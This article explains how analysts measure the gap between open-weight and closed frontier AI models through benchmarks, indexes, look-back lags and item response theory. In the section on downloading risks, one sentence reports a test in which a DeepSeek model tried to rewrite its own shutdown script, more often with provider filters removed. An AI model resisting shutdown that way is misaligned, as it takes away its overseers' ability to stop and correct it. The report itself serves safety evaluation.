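# Comparing open-weight and frontier AI models: why the gap depends on the task, and what one user's experience can show

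## What is being compared, and why the answers disagree

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API). The strongest models have mostly been closed, with open-weight models some way behind. People often measure this lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

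In a public exchange in June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI at work, put open models 8 to 12 months behind in coding. Ramez Naam, an author and technology investor, put the average lag at about four months.

Mollick was talking about coding and Naam about an average, so their answers don't necessarily conflict. Naam's four months matches a figure that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had published in late May for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. An open-weight model can be ten months behind on coding and four months behind overall if it is closer on everything else. For example, if the lags on five kinds of work were 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 months, the mean would be 4. (These numbers are invented, and an index averages scores rather than months, but the logic is similar.) Epoch AI's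 collection *Open-weight models* does show longer lags for hacking and for reasoning about furniture assembly than for the general index.

So both men could be right, but supporting Mollick's range requires evidence from coding tasks, and the gap varies widely from one kind of coding task to another.

### The terms

Developers can publish a model's training data and code along with its weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build several open models, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include all three. Few well-known models qualify. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

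Sources define "open-weight" differently, though. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, calls a model "fully open" if it has a recognised open-source licence and "open weight" if its use is restricted. DeepSeek's models are fully open by that definition but only open-weight by Lambert's. RedMonk found effectively no performance advantage for either of its two groups, so "open-weight" can cover both when comparing performance.

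Few people run the largest open-weight models themselves. Most use a provider, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. For example, customers can use Amazon's new model Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock service, or download the weights and run them on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Other companies connect users to providers. One of them, OpenRouter, gives access to hundreds of models from dozens of providers (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Two people who say they use the same open-weight model may therefore be using different installations of it.

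A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, often "pass@1", the share of tasks a model gets right with one attempt at each. RedMonk treats benchmarks as the least bad way to compare models, but warns that developers usually report their own scores and that the test set-up varies. The resulting differences in score are sometimes small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for its own model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, while Amazon (2026) got 63.3% for the same model.

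Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running a command, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions, memory and a budget. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming, and Antigravity CLI is Google's.

The harness complicates any claim about which model is better. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports coding scores for pairs of model and harness. Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity CLI scores 59, and Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code scores 58. Those two scores don't show whether the one-point difference comes from the model or the harness. In a post quoted in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert makes the wider point that today's models are systems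 with far more to them than weights. Someone who downloads the weights gets only part of that system.

### The leading models in December 2026

On 18 November, the closed models Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI held the top two places in Artificial Analysis's general ranking, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, also closed, was third. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American ones. Other open-weight models in current comparisons include GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Mistral Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

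This list will date quickly, since Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. It also leaves out models that the laboratories have built but not released, so "frontier" here means the best models the public can use. As Raschka points out, private models may have reached the same scores earlier.

A model can be listed as open-weight before its weights are released. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Kimi as the top open-weight model, with a note that the weights were still to come. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they later appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A comparison limited to weights that people could download on 27 October would have had to use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3 instead, and would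 have found a larger gap.

### Three questions

People who ask how far behind open-weight models are may want to know which model is better on average, on a given task, or for a given person. An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

An average depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each gets, and somebody has to choose both. Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index show how much the choice matters. On 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had scored 55, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index that dropped three tests, added two, and revised or replaced three more. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi now scored 46.

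The index had changed which tests it averaged, while the models stayed the same. One of the added tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, consists of 70 scientific research tasks for agents and makes up 15% of the new index. When Amazon ran a version of this test, Opus 5.5 scored 61.2 and Kimi 35.7. If Artificial Analysis saw a similar difference, that test alone would account for nearly four of the twelve points in the new gap (0.15 × 25.5 ≈ 3.8). Neither version of the index is the true one, because each averages over a different collection of work. In April, Lambert (2026) had already objected in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities open models have matched.

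Comparing models on a single task avoids the problem of how to weight different tasks, provided the task is narrow enough. "Coding" is too broad, as two coding benchmarks in Amazon's table of results show. Amazon ran both Kimi and Opus 5.5 on them itself. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the open-weight Kimi beats Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3. On ProgramBench, where agents write programs and Amazon counts the ones that come out almost right, Kimi loses by 24.1 to 68.8. Amazon was promoting Ergo when it published these figures, so Ergo's own scores should be treated with care, but it had no obvious motive to favour either Kimi or Opus 5.5. Mollick's lag of 8 to 12 months might be fair for work like ProgramBench, but by December there was no lag on work like DeepSWE.

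Neither Mollick's figure nor Naam's settles which model suits a given person, which also depends on that person's tasks, harness, budget and habits of checking. One commenter under the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, a far smaller open-weight model, and sometimes chose the smaller one. It automated the dull parts of programming but needed close supervision. That need would count as a defect on a benchmark, but supervising the model kept the commenter in touch with the code.

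Personal preference can also favour closed models more than benchmark scores do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, because of qualities that benchmarks capture badly. On this view, the difference matters most to people who constantly bring new kinds of problems, such as office workers with an AI assistant. This is an experienced observer's judgement, not a measurement. If it is right, these people will see a bigger gap than the averages suggest, while a company that runs one routine task many times may see none.

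Individual trials are also often very small. Willison tries new models by asking them to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Kimi's best attempt had a good bicycle frame and feet on the pedals, but both legs were on the same side of the frame. The test is quick and entertaining, but it is little evidence of how well a model would do accounting work.

### Who needs the answer

Much of what interests buyers is price. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge). Gillin cites figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, showing that the open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. He also quotes Dheeraj Pandey, the head of the software firm DevRev, who says he gets almost the same accuracy on enterprise tasks from open-weight models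 as from frontier ones. Pandey's comparison uses a benchmark that DevRev made, covering tasks that matter to DevRev. Buyers with similar work could save a lot of money by using open-weight models, but judging by ProgramBench, this would be unwise for those who need agents to write whole programs.

Factors other than performance can also hold buyers back. Mozilla published a survey of about 1,400 developers in which 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge and 17% named models that weren't good enough.

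Security planners care about specific dangerous skills and how long it takes before anyone can download a model that has them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an Interconnects essay, treats the delay between a closed laboratory first having a capability and its appearance in open models as useful, because it leaves time to prepare. A planner estimating that delay should look at hacking specifically, since a general index could make it look too long or too short. Developers can also deliberately limit a model's hacking skill while keeping it strong at coding. Moonshot says that Kimi K3.1 Pro rivals the top American models on coding and that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin,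 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Downloading brings a further risk because someone who runs the weights at home can leave off the filters a provider may apply. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. A comparison that uses only the hosted version would miss this difference.

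Governments have begun to treat open-weight models as a separate subject. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an American order that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement, and a Chinese proposal that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Under the Chinese proposal, open-source technology would be approved automatically.

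DeepSeek now makes the comparison part of its release policy. On 3 December it published conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Approving a model for a hosted service will no longer also approve the release of its weights. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek will measure each candidate against the strongest model that people can already download and against the leading closed models. The choice of tests will affect which models the public can download, since a candidate could trail the leading closed models on a general index and still be better at hacking than anything already available for download.

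## How a single number for the gap is made

Most published figures for the gap come from two steps. Analysts combine each model's results on many tests into one score, then convert the difference between two models' scores into time. Choices at each step can change the figure by months, even when the models stay the same.

The simplest way to combine tests is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one with nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of the tests contribute a percentage, such as the share of tasks solved. AA-Briefcase, in which agents prepare documents for simulated business projects, instead produces a rating from pairwise comparisons of submissions. To include this rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from it and divides by 2,000. A lead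 of 100 rating points therefore becomes 5 percentage points, which add 0.75 points to the index because the test has a weight of 15%. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled that, and nothing about the models determines which divisor is right.

Averages like this are hard to use for measuring a lag in time, because the tests in them have to be replaced as models improve. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index and added two harder tests. The best models had saturated GPQA Diamond, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Scores from before and after such a revision aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 3 September, 53 on the version in use on 23 October, and 57 on the version released four days later. On a plot of these scores by date,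 the model would appear to get worse and then partly recover. To calculate a lag, an analyst needs a scale on which last year's scores can be compared with today's.

### Looking back along an index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is meant to put models' capabilities on a single scale. The gap for an open-weight model is then the number of days between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

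The gap can be measured in points or in time, and the scores Epoch AI published in May show that one measure can change sharply while the other barely changes. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, had passed that level by 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind when it came out. It was also about 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points while the lag grew by only three days.

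Epoch's figure of four months is an average of such comparisons since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is much less stable than these round numbers suggest. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released two weeks before Kimi K2.6, scored 149.9. That is a hair below GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 in August 2025, so the look-back gives GLM-5.1 a lag of eight months. Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points higher and gets a lag of five. The cause is that the closed frontier moves in steps. It stayed near 150 for several months and then jumped, so two open-weight models just below and just above the step look very different in months even if they are nearly the same in ability. (Both lags are longer than Epoch's average of four months, so Epoch's procedure probably differs in some detail from this simple version.)

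Measurement error makes this worse. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A true score at the bottom of that range would put the model more than eight months behind, while one at the top would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro on the day of its release. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lag. The intervals for other strong models also extend further above the estimate than below it, which suggests that much of the error is shared, and shared error cancels when two models are compared. Still, an estimated lag of four months on this index doesn't rule out three or six.

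Raschka applied the look-back to a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which the company launched in October to track models over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The figure of 93 days depends on the day Raschka calculated it. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Counting from 23 October, when customers could first use Kimi through Moonshot's API, it would have been 52. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. It is therefore shortest on release days, and on a random day it would usually be longer. Raschka's list of release-day lags runs from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

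Converting points to days also hides how fast the frontier is moving. Ergo scored 323, 14 points below Kimi, and its lag on 3 December was 84 days longer. So the closed frontier took roughly 84 days over the summer to gain those 14 points. It gained about 31 points in the next 93 days. A three-month lag in December therefore meant a bigger difference in ability than it would have in September. If progress in closed models keeps speeding up, the lag could stay at three months while the gap in points keeps growing.

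### Starting and stopping a clock

A second method does not need a combined scale. The analyst takes one benchmark at a time and marks off scores on it, for example every five percentage points. For each mark that both kinds of model have passed, the lag is the time from when a closed model first passed it to when an open-weight model first did. Pooling these lags across many benchmarks gives a typical lag and shows how much it varies.

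For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released the open-weight R1 on 20 January 2025. On any benchmark where o1-preview was the first model to pass a given score and R1 was the first open-weight model to pass it, the gap is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

If one pair of models accounts for five marks on the same benchmark, it is better to count them once, because they reflect a single event. Missing models are harder to deal with. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, and if nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed a mark first, the measured gap will be too long. Someone has to judge for each mark whether the recorded first crosser was plausibly the real one, and discard the mark if not.

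A lag can be dated to its start or its end. The 130 days could describe September 2024, when a closed model reached the score, or January 2025, when an open-weight model matched it. Dated to its start, the lag is forward-looking and measures how long open-weight models will take to reach what closed models can do now. Dated to its end, it is backward-looking and measures the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model has matched. People planning ahead usually want the first, but only the second is available for the present, because open-weight models have not yet matched the newest closed models. For example, in December 2026 nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to score 368 on the Progress Index.

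Leaving out the marks that open-weight models haven't matched yet makes recent lags look too short. Suppose open-weight models take anywhere from two to ten months to match a closed model. Of the marks that closed models passed three months ago, open-weight models will have matched only those that took two or three months. Averaging those lags and dating them to when the closed models passed the marks would make it seem that open-weight models had suddenly become very quick to catch up. Backward-looking lags avoid this bias because they credit every open-weight release with the gaps it closed, however old those gaps were.

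Luck also distorts the method. If a model would solve 48% of a benchmark's tasks in the long run, it will still score 55% or more on a 100-task version about one time in ten. If testers run five equally good models, there is about a 40% chance that at least one scores that high. So the first model to pass a mark tends to be one that got lucky, and the more models a group has, the earlier one of them passes by luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which makes the first closed model pass too early and the lag look too long. Open-weight models also pass some marks early by luck, but this only partly offsets the bias. The look-back along an index has the same weakness, because it compares an open-weight model with the highest closed score so far.

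*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. It uses a separate set of benchmarks for each era, on the grounds that a benchmark is informative only about the models of its time. It then measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of the era, using only one or two comparisons per era. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months. In the agentic era Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The study concludes that the catching-up time halves with each era.

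That conclusion is less certain than the individual measurements, because three eras give only two changes to compare. In the second, the catch-up time falls by 44% if the agentic era starts with Opus 4.5 and by 29% if it starts with GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues note that most experts date the era from Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 did better on the paper's own benchmarks. The method also measures how long open models take to match the first model of an era, and by then closed models have usually improved further.

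Cloutier and colleagues' result for the reasoning era also shows how much the choice of tests matters. Their 8.5 months and Raschka's 130 days for R1 both start on 12 September 2024. On the Progress Index, the original R1 had caught up by January 2025. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, it was still 12 points behind, so they measured the gap to May, when DeepSeek released an updated R1.

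### Item response theory

The third method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different papers. A student with 60% on a hard paper may be better than one with 80% on an easy paper. The method estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time. The results of students who answered both sets of questions show how the two papers compare in difficulty.

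CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It used this method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Its formula for the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The analyst searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole record of successes and failures.

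The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the first model's odds are e^(θ₁ − θ₂) times the second's. That ratio is the same for every task.

CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. This is close to the Elo scale used in chess, where 200 points multiply the odds by about 3.2 and 400 points by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On the Elo scale, that 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%.

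The same ratio looks very different on tasks of other difficulties:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate | GPT-5.5's predicted success rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

Two benchmarks can show gaps of 9 and 51 points even if one model is better than the other by the same amount on both. A small gap on an easy test therefore isn't evidence that the open-weight model is especially good at that subject. This is a good reason to use odds rather than percentages when comparing gaps across benchmarks.

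To convert points into months, CAISI plotted the abilities of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and drew a trend line through each group. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

CAISI gives GPT-5.5's and DeepSeek's scores a margin of error of 28 points each. If those errors are independent, the 460-point difference has a margin of about 40, and GPT-5.5's odds are between 11 and 18 times DeepSeek's. This margin covers only the error in fitting the formula, not the possibility that the formula is wrong or that a different choice of tasks would have changed the result. CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight. It ran DeepSeek on three maths benchmarks and one abstract reasoning benchmark, so the abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as the three maths benchmarks combined.

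Raschka's figure relies on this method too. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index is an item response theory estimate of general capability that uses each model's highest-scoring effort setting. The choice of setting can change which model ranks higher. On the separate Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort, above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46, but only 35 at low effort.

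### What one number assumes

CAISI's formula gives each model a single ability, so it can't represent a model that is better or worse at a particular kind of task than its ability and the task's difficulty would predict. Statisticians call this missing term the model-by-task interaction. Including it would change the formula to p = σ(θ − δ + γ), with a separate γ for each pairing of model and task. An analyst who reports a single gap assumes that γ is zero, or at least that it averages out over the tasks the reader cares about.

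A single score can misstate the gap on particular kinds of task. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, about 200 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which implies that Opus had three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. But DeepSeek did better on all three maths benchmarks, by one to five percentage points. Some of that could be chance, though chance is less likely to explain why DeepSeek led on all three.

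Closed models differ from one another in the same way. Lee reports versions of Epoch's index for separate subjects in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it 164 to 167 in software engineering. A programmer who chose Astra for its higher overall score would have picked the model that does worse on the software engineering benchmarks.

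The best argument for a single number is that models that are good in one area are usually good in others. GPT-5.5 came first or joint first on all nine benchmarks in CAISI's comparison, which range from hacking to olympiad maths. CAISI chose the version of item response theory that gives each model a single ability score, partly because it predicted results well. Artificial Analysis says on its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page that intelligence generally carries over from one use to another, though some tests may be more relevant to certain uses.

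Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and called the shared part a general factor. They look for it with factor analysis, which finds the smallest set of underlying abilities that would roughly reproduce a table of scores. If one ability reproduces most of the table, replacing the table with one number per model loses little information.

How much it loses depends on which models are in the table. Suppose a model's score on a task is its general ability plus a skill specific to that task, and that the specific skills are unrelated to one another. Suppose also that general ability varies by 20 points across models and specific skill by 5, where both figures are standard deviations, a measure of typical distance from the average. The correlation between models' scores on two different tasks is then the variance of general ability divided by the total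 variance:

20² / (20² + 5²) = 400 / 425 ≈ 0.94

A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on one task predict scores on the other perfectly, so with 0.94 the single number does very well. Now keep only the top models, which are all roughly as capable as one another, so that general ability varies by just 3 points. The specific skills vary as much as before, and the correlation becomes

3² / (3² + 5²) = 9 / 34 ≈ 0.26

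Among the top models, a high score on one task is now a poor predictor of the score on another, even though the way models work has not changed.

The numbers 20, 5 and 3 are invented, but real scores bunch up at the top in the same way. On Epoch's scale, GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a difference of 33 points. The flagship models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released between February and April 2026 all fall between 155 and 160. Someone can trust the index to choose between a 2023 model and a 2026 one for almost any purpose, but to choose between two of that spring's flagships, they would do better to look at tests of the work they have in mind.

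In the same invented example, a model that is 20 points better in general will lose to the weaker one on about one kind of task in 400, and a model that is 3 points better will lose on about one in three. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one falls between these cases. Epoch's average for early 2026 was 8 points, and with that lead the closed model would lose on about one kind of task in eight. So even if the single number is accurate and the closed model is clearly better overall, the open-weight model should still win on a minority of tasks. A few such wins are consistent with the index, so it isn't evidence that they are flukes.

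Analysts can also estimate more than one ability for each model. In multidimensional item response theory, a model might have separate levels for reasoning and factual knowledge, and each question draws on them in different proportions. In September, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* introduced a method for auditing benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure. Methods like this could describe the gap better, but they would no longer give a single number for how far behind open-weight models are.

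### How much the index matters

The gap between two models can change a lot when the index changes. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3.2 of its index with version 5. On the old version, as Willison noted, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of three closed flagships, with 55 against 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. On the new one, Kimi fell to 46 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

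The results that Artificial Analysis published with version 5 show where the new 12-point gap comes from. Multiplying the difference between Opus 5.5 and Kimi on each test by the test's weight gives its contribution:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks for agents) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
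| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

(Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the best open-weight model on FrontierCode, with 28%, so Kimi can't have scored higher than that.)

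These four tests, all new or revised in version 5, carry half the weight of the index and account for at least 11 points of the 12-point gap. The other half covers office work, documents, command-line tasks and factual knowledge. An index of only the first four tests would put Kimi about 22 points behind Opus 5.5, while an index of the rest would put it about 2 points behind, give or take some rounding. Artificial Analysis chose this mix partly because it wanted harder tasks and more tests that developers can't see in advance. But a company that wants to automate office work would be right to pay more attention to the other half of the index.

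New closed models then widened the gap. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra. That puts it at about 62, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi at 46 to 47 in early December, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The score is plausible, but the gap fits October's closed models better than December's, since Kimi was at least 15 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

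Kimi was 3 points behind the leader before the revision. Changing the tests added 9 points to the gap, and new closed models added at least 3 more over the following weeks.

Revisions also change the gaps between closed models. In early September, GPT-6 Astra was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. By 23 October, after further revisions, the two were level.

An index built with item response theory is less affected by this, because replacing an easy test with a hard one shouldn't change a model's estimated ability. But the estimates still change when new results come in. In an earlier estimate, from autumn 2025, Epoch AI put open-weight models three months and 7 points behind, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Those two models were about 6 points apart on Epoch's scale at the time, but less than 3 points apart in the scores from the following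 May. The 7 points of 2025 and the 8 points of 2026 therefore aren't quite in the same units, so they don't show that the gap grew by one point.

The order of the models is much more stable than the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an ability scale from benchmark results to study how fast AI was getting cheaper for a given level of quality. When he removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But his estimate of the yearly fall in prices, which had been 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, changed by 0.49. The price index depended on the spacing between models as well as their order. The size of a gap also depends on spacing, so an estimate of it can be unstable even when the ranking is stable.

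### The forecast of parity by December 2026

In June 2026, a chart of the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index was going around on Twitter. Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended its trend in *Prediction*. He used the backward-looking lag, which had been falling since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026, when, by this reckoning, the best open-weight model would be as good as the best closed one.

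Dborin didn't take the projection of parity by Christmas very seriously. He applied the same method to 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which had also supplied the data for the first projection. The average lag across them was just under five months for the whole period, and the trend was almost completely flat, which implied no progress towards parity.

Open-weight models had not reached parity by 3 December, the forecast date, when Raschka put the lag at 93 days. His figure uses the Progress Index and Dborin's line used the Intelligence Index, so this isn't an exact check of the forecast, but Kimi was also well behind on the Intelligence Index by then.

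For a few days in October, though, the forecast had looked quite good. On version 4.3.2 of the index, only Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag was no longer than the time Opus 5.5 had been on sale. The line would have looked nearly right to a reader who checked on 23 October and badly wrong to one who checked on 27 October. Extending it meant assuming that open-weight models would keep improving at the same rate and that the same kinds of improvement would keep raising their scores on the index.

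Dborin's separate benchmarks suggest what those things were. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on coding, but had risen moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

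## How the gap differs from task to task

The eight-month lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 combines results from several kinds of test. DeepSeek tied with GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, on one of them and was 39 points behind it on another.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School maths contest | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
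| SMT 2025 | School maths contest | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School maths contest | 100% | 97% | none |
| FrontierScience | Hard science problems | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
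| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |

The last column divides GPT-5.5's odds of success by DeepSeek's, so 1 means no gap. On FrontierScience, for example, GPT-5.5's odds are 79/21, or about 3.8, and DeepSeek's are 74/26, or about 2.8, so the ratio is 1.3. PortBench gives partial credit for each hidden check that the rewritten program passes, so its ratio is only roughly comparable to the others.

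### Near-perfect scores

The tie on PUMaC is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at maths, because both got nearly everything right. Going from 96% to 99% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four, nearly as much as the whole gap on PortBench, but on SMT, which has 58 problems, it means solving fewer than two more. So neither the odds ratio of 1 on PUMaC nor the ratio of 4 on SMT, a similar contest, is a reliable measure of the gap. No ratio can be calculated for OTIS-AIME, because GPT-5.5 made no mistakes.

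At this level, even rounding changes the ratio for GPQA-Diamond, which is 2.7 with the whole percentages above but 2.3 with the decimals CAISI published in July. The wording of the prompt matters more. CAISI tested another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the same maths contests using a prompt the developer recommended, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. That is more than the difference between the models on any of the three contests.

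Either model will do for someone who needs school-level contest problems solved, but the tie doesn't show how the models compare on harder maths.

Closed models are also reaching or nearing the maximum score on harder tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. GPT-5.5 had scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July results. Once a closed model has reached 100%, the gap on that test can only stay the same or shrink, however fast closed models are improving at the underlying skill.

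A benchmark can hide the gap between models when they all score near the top, as successive versions of Terminal-Bench show. On version 2.1, according to Mozilla, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3% and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. On the harder version 4.0, Kimi K3 scored 13%. Terminal-Bench's results for version 3.0, which is also harder than 2.1 and has 74 tasks, include a closed model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 5.1%.

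### What the ratios can show

Excluding the maths contests, the ratios in the table run from 1.3 to 5.2. It is probably partly true that DeepSeek is nearly level with GPT-5.5 at science and bug fixing and far behind at hacking and rewriting programs, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

Measurement error makes the size of these gaps uncertain. CAISI's standard errors for SWE-Bench Verified are 1.8 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.8 for DeepSeek. If the errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. On FrontierScience there may be no gap. The gap on PortBench is between roughly 22 and 46 points, so it is certainly real and very likely bigger than the one on SWE-Bench Verified.

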